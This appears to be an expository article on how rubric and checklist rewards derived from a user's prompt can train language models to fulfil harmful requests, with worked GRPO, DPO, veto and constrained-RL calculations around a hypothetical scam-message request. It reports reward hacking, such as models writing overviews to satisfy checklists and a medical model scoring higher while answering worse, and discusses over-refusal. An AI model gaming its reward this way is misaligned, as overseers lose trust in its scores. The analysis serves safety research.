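# Harmful requests and reward criteria derived from the user's prompt

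## How a user's request becomes a training reward

Developers shape much of a language model's behaviour with rewards. They have the model answer a prompt several times, score the answers, and adjust the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can score answers to arithmetic or coding problems, but usually not answers to requests such as "plan my week" or "explain this contract". Since about 2025, a popular substitute has been to have a second language model read the request and list what a good answer would contain. Another model then marks each answer against that list, which is called a *rubric*, or a *checklist* if every item is a yes-or-no question. Items that come from the user's own prompt are called *request-derived criteria*, and under them a good answer is one that does what the prompt asks.

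Most prompts are harmless, so it is usually sensible to judge an answer by how well it gives the user what they want. But some users ask for malware or for help stalking a former partner, and an accurate list of what they want is also a list of what the model should withhold. Training on that list can reward *harmful fulfilment*, which means giving the harmful help, and penalise refusals. How much this happens depends on who writes the list, who marks the answers, and what else affects the score.

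### Training after pretraining

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. It can then continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual next steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on good example answers. Then they collect judgements about which of two answers is better and use them to fit a *reward model*, a network that gives an answer a numerical score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise that score, with a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from where it began.

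Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, needs only preference pairs: a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. It first gives any answer $y$ a score for how much more probable that answer has become since training began:

$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy from the start of the run, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the frozen copy holds the model back. Training then minimises

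$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each step makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less so, and the push is larger where the model currently ranks the two the wrong way round.

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, works on groups of answers and needs a numerical reward for each. For one prompt the model samples $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, and each answer gets a *group-relative advantage*:

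$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four answers receive rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.41, so the advantages are roughly +1.2, +0.7, −0.7 and −1.2. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this family of methods the dominant paradigm for reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, though the methods differ in how they scale rewards.

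DPO and GRPO both compare answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to that prompt changes neither update, so only how the answers score relative to one another matters.

### Refusals and the rules behind them

A *refusal* is an answer that declines a request, and *refusal training* rewards a model for refusing harmful requests. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes the desired response to an unsafe request as a refusal with a brief apology and a statement that the model cannot comply. The accompanying paper, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), explains that a general guideline like "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the definition of harm to the grading model, while a company with a product needs to specify which prompts the model should refuse and how. Such criteria are *policy criteria*,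 which come from the developer's safety rules regardless of what the user asked for.

The opposite mistake is *over-refusal*, declining a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. Testers look for it with safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, and counts refusals of the safe prompts as over-refusal. It also labels refusal and harm separately. A response that does not refuse may still give no real help, so a falling refusal rate does not necessarily mean that the model is fulfilling more harmful requests.

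A *policy layer* is any component that applies safety rules to prompts, rubrics, rewards or outputs, separately from the criteria derived from the request. *RUBAS* (2026), a training method for models that use software tools, puts one in the rubric writer's instructions. The writer receives the user's request and a risk category, and for harmful requests it must require refusal and switch off the helpfulness criteria.

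An *instruction hierarchy* is an order of authority among the instructions that reach a model. Usually the developer's policy comes first, then the system message of the operator (the business that builds a product on the model), then the user's message, and last any text that the model quotes or retrieves. A rubric written from the user's message alone leaves out the developer's policy and the operator's system message, which usually outrank it.

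### From prompt to checklist

Systems that train on rubrics differ in many details but have much the same structure, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes formally. A *rubric generator* turns a prompt into criteria, and the model being trained samples answers. A *judge*, which may be a language model or an ordinary program, scores each answer on each criterion. An *aggregation rule* then combines those scores into one reward or one preference, and an update such as GRPO or DPO changes the model.

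Reinforcement learning from checklist feedback is a well-documented example. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* to make models follow complicated instructions. Reinforcement learning on open-ended answers had typically used a few fixed criteria, such as "helpfulness" and "harmfulness", and they wanted criteria that change with each instruction.

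They generated checklists for 130,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. They define each checklist item as a yes-or-no question about a candidate answer, and an answer is acceptable if and only if it gets a yes on every item. The items should also be "natural", meaning that the instruction entails them, so the instruction alone determines which answers are acceptable.

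Viswanathan and colleagues compared two ways of writing the list. The *direct* method prompts a language model to extract a checklist from the instruction. This is simple, but the items may do little more than repeat parts of the instruction. In the *candidate-based* method, four models of different sizes produce answers of varying quality, then a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, writes a checklist of all the ways such answers could fail and gives each item an importance weight from 0 to 100. The researchers assessed 50 instructions by hand and preferred the candidate-based list 56% of the time and the direct list 38%. The largest gap was in whether each item tests a single thing, where the scores were 90 and 68. *AutoChecklist* (2026), a software library for building such lists, still makes a similar distinction between generators that work directly from the input and those that contrast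 better and worse answers.

The candidate answers expose the generator to failures that the user never thought to rule out. But Viswanathan and colleagues treat a failure as the absence of some aspect of the instruction. Seeing more bad answers therefore helps the generator write a list that detects when a response falls short of the request, without giving it any particular reason to add an item on whether the request should be fulfilled.

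In early training runs, models learned to produce a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, which apparently satisfied many checklist items with little effort. The researchers responded by adding a "universal requirement" to every checklist, at the maximum weight of 100. It is the only criterion present for every prompt, and it covers whether the answer directly addresses the request without off-topic material and whether its tone suits the instruction. It would make up between 19% and 36% of the total weight if added to the three sample checklists that the researchers print.

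### From checklist to update

The model in training produces two answers to each prompt. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, now acting as judge, scores each answer on each checklist item from 0 to 100. Single scores are noisy, so the researchers sample 25 per item and average them. If a short program can check an item exactly, such as whether the text contains a given word, they also run the program, count a pass as 100 and a failure as 0, and average that with the judge's score.

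In one of their examples, a user asks for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?", and the checklist has two items: whether the text is in Spanish, and whether it translates the sentence accurately and completely. One answer is a normal Spanish greeting, and the other is a jumble of fragments in several languages. The judge model gave both answers 100 without the checklist, but gave the greeting 95.2 and the jumble 0 with it.

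The judge's instructions determine how it scores an unexpected kind of answer. They call for a score of 0 when the text fails the requirement or offers nothing usable towards it. They also tell the judge to "ignore other aspects of response quality not implied by the question", where "the question" is the checklist item being scored. This is good practice for consistent marking, but it also means that a judge following the instruction will disregard any merit or fault that no item mentions.

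Each answer's overall score is the average of its item scores, weighted by importance. Before training, Viswanathan and colleagues keep only the 40% of pairs whose two answers differ most on at least one criterion, since near-identical answers teach the model little. Choosing pairs by the difference in overall score worked about as well, and results collapsed only when the researchers discarded 90% of the data. In each remaining pair, they label the answer with the higher overall score "chosen" and the other "rejected", then train the model on these pairs with DPO.

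Scoring the pairs takes far more computing than training. It took about four days on eight H100 GPUs, and each training run then took roughly three hours. Averaging 5 judge scores instead of 25 cut the scoring time by 55% and kept much of the benefit.

### What the method gains

The interest comes from the results in the table, which gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, before and after further training. For the Skywork column, the DPO procedure was the same, but a strong off-the-shelf reward model picked the preferred answers. IFEval tests compliance with format rules that a program can verify, InFoBench and FollowBench test compliance with detailed requirements, and Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often the model's answer to a general query beats a reference model's.

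| Benchmark | Before | Skywork reward model | Direct checklists | Candidate-based checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, per prompt, loose | 75.0 | 75.8 | 74.3 | 77.3 |
| IFEval, per prompt, strict | 72.5 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 72.6 |
| InFoBench, overall | 78.1 | 82.0 | 84.3 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 69.5 | 72.8 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | – | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | – | 36.2 |

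Checklist feedback was the only method in the comparison that helped on every benchmark, although the gain on strict IFEval was tiny and the Skywork model did much better on AlpacaEval. On FollowBench, the score improved most for content constraints, which are qualifiers that narrow down which answers are valid, rising from 60.0 to 66.4. Viswanathan and colleagues take this to mean that checklists push a model to attend to the whole instruction. For Qwen2.5-7B with no earlier instruction training, checklists did worse on FollowBench than plain fine-tuning on WildChat conversations (51.7 against 55.8). In the conference version of the paper, Viswanathan and colleagues also report improvements for two instruction-tuned models from other families, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

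None of these numbers concerns harmful requests, and the training data would have contained few of them because the researchers filtered out toxic WildChat conversations, along with those that were not in English or ran longer than two turns. They note that checklist scores agree poorly with safety judgements and that the method is no substitute for safety training. The filter was applied to the data set, so someone who runs only the checklist generator and the judge on unfiltered prompts does not get its screening.

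### The weighted sum

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, took the step that Viswanathan and colleagues had left for later and fed rubric scores straight into GRPO. A prompt $x$ comes with $k$ criteria. Criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$, and $c_j(x, y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ meets it and 0 if not. The reward is

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

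If the weights are non-negative, the reward ranges from 0 for an answer that meets none of the criteria to 1 for an answer that meets all of them. Dividing by the total weight puts rewards from long and short rubrics on the same scale. A maths problem with a single right answer is a special case with one criterion of weight 1.

In their experiments, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and labelled each one "essential" (weighted 1.0), "important" (0.7), "optional" (0.3) or "pitfall" (0.9). Pitfall criteria reward an answer for avoiding a likely error. Qwen2.5-7B then sampled 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. The researchers also tried a variant in which the judge saw the whole rubric and combined the criteria itself into one score from 1 to 10. This variant did best overall. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, it achieved relative gains of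 up to 31% over a judge that had no rubric.

One of their medical rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours. A standard formula yields 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because rapid correction is dangerous. The rubric has seven items with a total weight of 5.3. An answer could apply the formula and use the patient's data correctly, but then recommend giving the full 780 at once. If it met no other item, it would score 1.0 + 0.7 = 1.7, for a reward of 1.7/5.3, or about 0.32.

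The cautious dose did not come from the question. Gunjal and colleagues gave the rubric generator a reference answer with each prompt, as a stand-in for expert judgement, so their criteria are only partly derived from the request. In a separate comparison on HealthBench, a model trained on rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9%, while one trained on rubrics written without them scored 32.0%. A second input to the generator can thus add a consideration that the user never raised, and caution about harm could in principle be added the same way.

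The weighted sum remains a common choice. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) object that quite different patterns of passes and failures can earn the same total, and they propose a statistical replacement. Under a weighted sum, an answer can make up for failing one item by meeting others, though some of the other rules in use forbid this. The reward also depends on the judge, so two laboratories with identical rubrics and formulas may still be training on rather different rewards. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained one model on the medical and science rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards* with five different judges, and the choice of judge alone produced a substantial spread in the results.

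### Fixed criteria and criteria written per prompt

A developer could skip the rubric generator and judge every response against the same list of criteria. Gunjal and colleagues tried this with generic criteria, such as that the response is concise and contains correct information. The model learned less, because generic criteria miss what a particular question requires. This partly explains why developers write criteria for each prompt.

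Shan and Shao describe the relation between the two approaches in terms of probability. Criteria that apply to every input are a *prior*, $P(\mathcal{R})$, a view of what makes answers good before seeing the prompt. Their example is Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a written set of principles guides the feedback on every answer. A rubric for one prompt is a draw from, or a single estimate of, the *posterior* $P(\mathcal{R} \mid x)$, the criteria that matter for the prompt $x$. They call this a way of organising the field, since few of the systems compute these distributions.

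Even taken loosely, the framing implies that a posterior should carry something of the prior. If the prior includes a principle such as "do not help people hurt others", then a prompt that asks for such help should make that principle weigh more heavily in the rubric. But Shan and Shao list the prior behind both checklist feedback and *Rubrics as Rewards* as "implicit". That prior is unwritten and consists of whatever the generating model learned in its own training, so models may differ in how strongly they are disposed to add a safety item, and some may not be disposed to add one at all.

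In checklist feedback, the universal requirement is an explicit criterion that stays the same for every request. It therefore builds in a small written assumption about what makes a response good. The requirement is about addressing the request, though it could have been about safety.

### What "do what the prompt asks" leaves out

One user might ask for a short, friendly email that persuades employees to sign up for a first-aid course through a link before Friday. Another might ask for the same kind of email, with a link and the same deadline, to persuade a bank's customers to enter their passwords on a counterfeit site. A generator that lists what each user wants will produce nearly the same rubric for both: the email is short and friendly, includes the link and deadline, and would make the reader inclined to click. A skilful answer to either prompt meets every item, while a polite refusal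 scores equally badly on both because it meets almost none.

Each $c_j(x, y)$ measures how fully an answer $y$ delivers some part of a request $x$. Whether $x$ is harmful depends on what would happen in the world if someone fulfilled it, and a judge can score every $c_j$ correctly without considering that. Because the criterion "do what the prompt asks" doesn't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, the two email prompts, which differ in little else, get matching rubrics and rewards. A developer can make the rewards differ by adding a policy criterion, a prompt filter or a reference answer that declines. The rewards may also differ even if the developer adds none of these, because the generator or judge has its own safety training.

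## What the reward formulas imply for a harmful request

Suppose a user asks for a text message that will trick strangers into sending money. A rubric generator turns the request into three items: the message asks for the money (weight 100), the sender seems believable (90), and the reader has a reason to act today (80). As in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, the pipeline adds a universal item, also weighted 100, about addressing the request. The developer adds a safety item at the maximum weight of 100, which an answer passes if it doesn't help with fraud.

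The scores and updates in this example come from applying published formulas to assumed marks, not from training a model. The assumptions are that the generator lists what the user wants without objecting, that the judge marks every item correctly, and that the model gives only two kinds of answer. One is a competent scam message, which passes the four items about the request but fails the safety item. The other is a plain refusal, which gets the opposite mark on each item.

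### A safety item in a weighted sum

Adding up weighted scores is the default way to combine rubric items, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026). The five weights total 470, so the two answers score

$$r_{\text{scam}} = \frac{100+90+80+100}{470} = \frac{370}{470} \approx 0.79, \qquad r_{\text{refusal}} = \frac{100}{470} \approx 0.21$$

Without the safety item the scores would be 1 and 0. The item narrows the gap, but the scam message still wins easily.

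More generally, let $w_S$ be the safety weight, $U$ the total weight of the items that only the scam message passes, and $T$ the total weight of the rubric. Items that both answers pass, or both fail, cancel out, and the difference is

$$r_{\text{refusal}} - r_{\text{scam}} = \frac{w_S - U}{T}$$

The refusal wins only if $w_S > U$, which here means a safety weight above 370. Item weights stop at 100, so no single item can exceed that threshold, though four safety items at full weight would. The threshold also rises as the request becomes more detailed. If the user's wishes filled ten items at 80 each, those items and the universal item would total 900, and the safety weight would have to exceed that.

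The scale in *Rubrics as Rewards* has the same problem. Even in its shortest rubrics, a single essential safety criterion would have a weight of 1.0, while the other six criteria would total at least 1.8. A refusal that met only the safety criterion would therefore score lower than a response that met only the other six.

The refusal still loses under looser assumptions about the judge. If the judge passes a courteous refusal on the universal item, the refusal scores 200/470, or 0.43, and the safety weight still has to exceed 270. If the 80-point item were a length limit instead, a short refusal would pass it and score 0.38.

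Some departures from the assumptions make the problem worse. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* points out that two criteria with equal weights can affect the reward unequally, because a judge may separate good from bad answers more sharply on one than on the other. If the judge gives the scam message 40 out of 100 for safety and the refusal 90, the safety item has only half its nominal effect, and its weight would have to exceed 740 for the refusal to win. The model might also write the scam message and append a warning about fraud. If the judge gives that answer half marks for safety, it scores 420/470, or 0.89, which is more than either original answer.

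Experimental evidence from medicine suggests that models exploit this property of sums. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of medical criteria. The model's score on the kind of criteria it trained on rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on physicians' criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers had also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to test what changed the reward. Naming one more concrete item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. When the researchers grouped the same criteria so that they had to be met together, the trained model recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. A language model, not clinicians, did all the scoring.

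### From a score gap to a training update

A gap of 0.79 to 0.21 sounds as if it should produce a stronger update than a gap of 0.51 to 0.49. Under GRPO it does not. When $k$ of the $G$ sampled answers are scam messages and the rest are refusals, the group-relative advantages are

$$A_{\text{scam}} = +\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{refusal}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) works out the algebra for answers marked right or wrong. The same algebra applies to any two reward values, because subtracting the mean removes their overall level and dividing by the standard deviation removes the distance between them. If one of eight answers is a scam message and the other seven are refusals, the advantages are $\sqrt{7} \approx +2.65$ for the scam message and $-1/\sqrt{7} \approx -0.38$ for each refusal.

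The table shows what happens to that group of eight as the developer raises the total safety weight. The last column is for Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Safety weight | Scam score | Refusal score | GRPO advantage, scam / each refusal | Dr. GRPO advantage, scam / each refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.875 / −0.125 |
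| 100 | 0.787 | 0.213 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.503 / −0.072 |
| 360 | 0.507 | 0.493 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.012 / −0.002 |
| 380 | 0.493 | 0.507 | −2.65 / +0.38 | −0.012 / +0.002 |

In this two-answer case, raising the safety weight from 0 to 360 under GRPO does not change the update, and raising it from 360 to 380 reverses the whole update. A developer who adds a moderately weighted safety item and sees the average rewards move closer together might reasonably, but wrongly, think that training has become safer.

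*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the division's tendency to inflate advantages in lopsided groups as a known flaw and recommends Dr. GRPO as the repair. For rewards of 0 and 1, dropping the division shrinks the advantages by a factor of nearly three in a group of eight with a single success, as calculated in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In the scam example, dropping the division also lets the safety weight weaken the push towards fulfilling the request, but training still favours fulfilment until the weight passes 370.

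A large advantage for one answer does not necessarily mean a large update for the prompt. Bay and Yearick show that the GRPO update for a prompt equals the contrast between the two kinds of answer multiplied by $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. That factor is 0.33 with one scam message in eight and 0.50 with four. For a given contrast, a single harmful answer in eight therefore produces about two-thirds of the largest possible update, and the update grows as harmful answers become more common, up to an even split.

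### What earlier refusal training protects

If all eight answers are refusals with the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the model. So a model that already refuses reliably can go through training on a bad rubric unharmed. But refusal training protects the model only by making harmful answers rare in the samples, and it doesn't change the reward.

Let $p$ be the probability that one sampled answer fulfils the request. A group of $G$ answers is unanimous with probability

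$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

When $p$ is 1%, about 7.7% of groups of eight contain at least one scam message, and the other 92% are unanimous. Across 1,000 such prompts, roughly 77 groups push towards fulfilment, compared with about 8 when $p$ is 0.1%. Larger groups are more likely to contain a harmful answer. With $p$ at 1%, about 15% of groups of 16 and 47% of groups of 64 contain one.

Under this rubric a refusal always scores lower than a harmful answer, so each mixed group makes a harmful answer more likely next time and no group makes it less likely. Only things outside the rubric can counteract this drift, such as the penalty for moving away from the starting model or other training data that rewards refusal. How far $p$ would rise in practice depends on these, so it can't be worked out from the algebra alone.

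Refusal-trained models can respond differently to the same harmful prompt when sampled again. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sampled answers to 876 harmful prompts from four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Across 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (the setting that controls randomness in sampling), the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it changed for 22.8% of prompts across five samples at temperature 1.0. Viswanathan and colleagues started from the same model in their checklist experiments and sampled at a higher temperature, 1.3.

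Those figures somewhat overstate the problem. They include changes from refusal to partial help and some judge noise, and requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Full compliance at temperature 1.0 averaged 3.0% across the four models. If every prompt had a 3% chance of full compliance, about 22% of groups of eight would contain at least one compliant answer. The true share would be lower because compliance is concentrated in a minority of prompts, but it would not be negligible. Larger models may well refuse more consistently.

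For eight refusals to cause no update, their scores must also be identical, which will rarely happen with judges that give graded marks. If seven refusals score 0.21 and one scores 0.22, the last gets the same +2.65 that a scam message would have got. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies very small differences, and reports better results without the division when rewards are graded and noisy. Random differences between refusals should roughly average out over many groups, but if refusals that discuss the requested message in some detail regularly gain a few points on the user's items, training would favour them over plain ones.

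DAPO, another GRPO variant, discards groups in which every response gets the same reward and samples more prompts to replace them. For the scam request, this removes the groups in which the model always behaved well and keeps those in which it sometimes didn't. The update from each mixed group stays the same, but mixed groups make up more of the batch.

### Choosing pairs for DPO

DPO learns from the pairs that the checklist pipeline's filter keeps, which are those whose two answers differ most on at least one item. A scam message and a refusal differ by 100 points, the maximum, on all five items, while two refusals hardly differ.

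Suppose again that the model fulfils the request 5% of the time. Among 1,000 such prompts, about 95 would yield one scam message and one refusal, about 902 would yield two refusals, and two or three would yield two scam messages. If the cutoff falls above the small differences between refusals, the filter removes nearly all of the 902 and keeps the 95 mixed pairs. In each mixed pair, the scam message has the higher weighted score and becomes the "chosen" answer. Mixed pairs make up under a tenth of the harmful prompts before filtering and nearly all of them afterward. Viswanathan and colleagues removed toxic conversations before this step, so this calculation shows what the rule would do to unfiltered prompts, not what happened in their data.

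Sampling more answers before choosing a pair makes a mixed pair more likely. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) takes the best and worst of eight answers and drops the pair if their scores are nearly equal. If 5% of answers fulfil the request, the chance that eight answers include both one that fulfils it and one that doesn't is about 34%, compared with 9.5% for two answers.

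At the start of a run, DPO's score for both answers is zero, however strongly the model already prefers to refuse, so that preference does not weaken DPO's first push either.

### Counting hard rules

A developer might hope to fix the weighted sum by treating some requirements as absolute. Liu and Wang's reward model, ReVeR, divides criteria into *hard rules*, which an answer either meets or fails, and *principles*, which the judge scores from 0 to 100. If an answer meets $n$ hard rules and its average score on the principles is $\bar{q}$, the reward is

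$$S = n + \frac{\bar{q}}{101}$$

The second term can never reach 1. An answer that meets more hard rules always wins, and the principles only break ties.

If the user's three items and the safety item are hard rules and the universal item is a principle, the scam message meets three hard rules and the principle, so it scores $3 + 100/101 \approx 3.99$. The refusal meets only the safety rule and scores 1. The original weights no longer affect the result. The refusal would have to meet four safety rules to be guaranteed the higher score. ReVeR's training rubrics average 4.9 criteria, of which 56% are hard rules, or about three per request.

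ReVeR would probably not make safety a hard rule. Its instructions to the rubric generator reserve hard rules for explicit requirements "in the instruction or authoritative context" and list safety among the qualities to label as principles. With safety as a principle, the scores are about 3.50 and 0.50, and a single hard rule from the user would outweigh it. A developer could get a hard rule for safety by putting a safety policy in the context field, which was empty in all of Liu and Wang's experiments, but the formula would still count that rule as one among several.

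A refusal can sometimes satisfy hard rules by accident. In one of Liu and Wang's test cases, a user wants a college recommendation that avoids two words and uses the letter p at least 15 times. An answer that recommends no college still meets three of the four hard rules. Similarly, if a scam request set a length limit and banned a word, a short refusal would easily earn two points. If there were also a safety rule, the refusal and the scam message would tie at three points each, and the principle about addressing the request would break the tie in favor of the scam message.

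### A veto

A true veto multiplies the whole reward by zero if the answer fails the safety item, whatever else it achieves:

$$r_{\text{veto}}(x,y) = m(x,y)\, r(x,y), \qquad m = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the safety item fails} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The scam message's score falls to 0, and the refusal's stays at 0.21. In a group of one scam message and seven refusals, the advantages change sign, to −2.65 for the scam message and +0.38 for each refusal. Adding more user items cannot change this as long as the refusal scores above zero.

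The result depends on which items have a veto. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies this kind of mask to every criterion that the rubric labels "essential". If the generator labels the user's three items essential as well, the refusal fails them and also scores 0. Because the two answers tie, the model learns nothing from the prompt. The published thresholds leave another gap, because the mask treats a score below 0.5 on an essential item as a failure but allows one partial score of 0.5 or more. The scam message with a warning attached would keep its score of 0.89 if it got half marks for safety.

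Some designs that resemble vetoes are only partial ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping criteria so that a group earns credit only if all its items hold. Each group also has a *failure clause*, a condition that cancels the group's credit. The group scores are still added together, so if the safety item forms its own group, the scam message loses 100 of the 470 points for failing it, as before. If the safety item shares a group with the 100-point user item, neither answer passes that group. The scam message keeps 270/470, or 0.57, and the refusal gets nothing. The design would work as a veto only if every group that the scam message would otherwise pass had a failure clause about fraud.

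*RUBAS* has "non-negotiable" criteria, but breaking one puts a penalty only on the dimension it belongs to, inside a weighted sum. Suppose the penalty is −1 and the scam message earns +1 for the task. With dimension weights $w_{\text{task}}$ and $w_{\text{safety}}$, its reward is

$$\frac{w_{\text{task}} - w_{\text{safety}}}{w_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{safety}}}$$

which is positive whenever the task weighs more. *RUBAS* fixes each weight between 0 and 3 and lets different kinds of prompt strike different balances between safety and usefulness. The scam message therefore gets a negative reward only if its kind of prompt gives safety more weight than the task.

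Even a true veto can strengthen refusal only if the model refuses in some of its sampled answers. If the model fulfils the request in all eight, all eight score 0 and there is no update.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI trains with a graded version of the veto. In the method that Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe, graders give each answer a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

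$$r = h \cdot s$$

A severe or definite violation of the safety policy gets $s = 0$, so a fully unsafe scam message gets a reward of zero however well it serves the user. The reward for a refusal depends on how the grader defines helpfulness. If $h$ is the share of request-derived items that the answer meets, a refusal has $h = 0$ and gets the same zero reward as the scam message. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by also counting indirect help, such as a clear explanation of the refusal or a useful alternative. A refusal that offers advice on recognising fraud might get $h = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.5.

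The problem arises at intermediate safety scores. An answer that does everything the user asked but gets $s = 0.5$ as a borderline violation earns $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, the same reward as the safe answer that is half as helpful. In general, a fully helpful answer with safety score $s$ earns more than a fully safe one with helpfulness score $h$ whenever $s > h$. A curt refusal with $h = 0.1$ would earn less than a fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.2.

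Whether this is a defect depends on what an intermediate safety score means. Yuan and colleagues reserve such scores for low-severity cases, where trading some safety for usefulness may be acceptable. For a scam message, the protection depends on the safety grader giving a score at or very near 0.

### Screening prompts first

Another approach keeps the formula and changes the rubric. A classifier reads each prompt, and if it flags the prompt as harmful, the pipeline replaces the prompt's rubric with one that rewards refusal. This *prompt gate* solves the scam example completely if the classifier recognises the request as harmful. If it does not, the original rubric stays in place and the scam message gets the highest reward.

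As an illustration, suppose a training set has 100,000 prompts, of which 2,000 are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged: rubric rewards refusal | Not flagged: rubric rewards fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts (2,000) | 1,800 | 200 |
| Harmless prompts (98,000) | 2,940 | 95,060 |

The pipeline still rewards harmful fulfilment on 200 prompts, and it now rewards refusal on 2,940 harmless ones. Because harmless prompts are far more common, the model should answer 62% of the prompts where refusal is rewarded. By the same arithmetic as before, if a model helps with one of these harmless requests seven times and refuses once, the refusal gets the +2.65. A stricter threshold for flagging would reduce false alarms but miss more harmful prompts. With 80% caught and 1% false alarms, the pipeline would miss 400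 harmful prompts and wrongly flag 980 harmless ones.

The classifier is probably more likely to miss requests that do not look harmful, and the model may be more inclined to answer those too. Larsen found that models refused somewhat more consistently when a prompt contained an obvious word such as "hack" or "bomb", and less consistently when it ran to several sentences, though both correlations were weak. When Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 for the same details about igniting fireworks material in two ways, it answered the neutral version in full but refused the one that sounded more suspicious. If classifiers and models make similar mistakes, a larger share of the sampled answers will be harmful for the 200 prompts the classifier misses than for the 1,800 it catches.

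### Limiting average harm

The last approach keeps helpfulness and harm apart. A *cost model* gives each answer a harm score $C(x,y)$, positive for unsafe answers and zero or negative for safe ones. Training then maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on cost. *Safe RLHF* (2023) starts from the requirement that every answer be safe, finds it too hard to guarantee, and replaces it with a limit on the average. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, write the core of the problem as

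$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le 0$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and the averages run over prompts and answers.

Very safe answers to some prompts can therefore offset unsafe answers to others. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation" and illustrates it with two answers whose costs are −10 and +5. The average cost is −2.5, so the constraint holds even though the second answer is unsafe. If the scam message has a cost of +5 and every other answer has a cost of −10, the constraint allows up to two-thirds of all answers to be scam messages.

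Algorithms usually enforce such a constraint by subtracting $\lambda C$ from the reward. They use one multiplier $\lambda$ for all prompts, which rises when the average cost is too high and falls otherwise. Without its safety item, the rubric gives the scam message 1 and the refusal 0. If the refusal has a cost of −10, the scam message's reward is 1 higher than the refusal's and its penalty is $15\lambda$ higher, so it scores higher overall whenever $\lambda$ is below about 0.067. A training set full of harmless conversations could push $\lambda$ below that. Peng and colleagues saw a comparable effect in an experiment that started from a model whose average cost was already under the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not make the model any safer.

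Chittepu and colleagues add a statistical test on held-out data and return a model only if the test gives high confidence that its average cost meets the limit. This guards against misjudging the average from limited data. It does not limit the cost of any single answer, so a model that writes some scam messages among many safe answers can pass.

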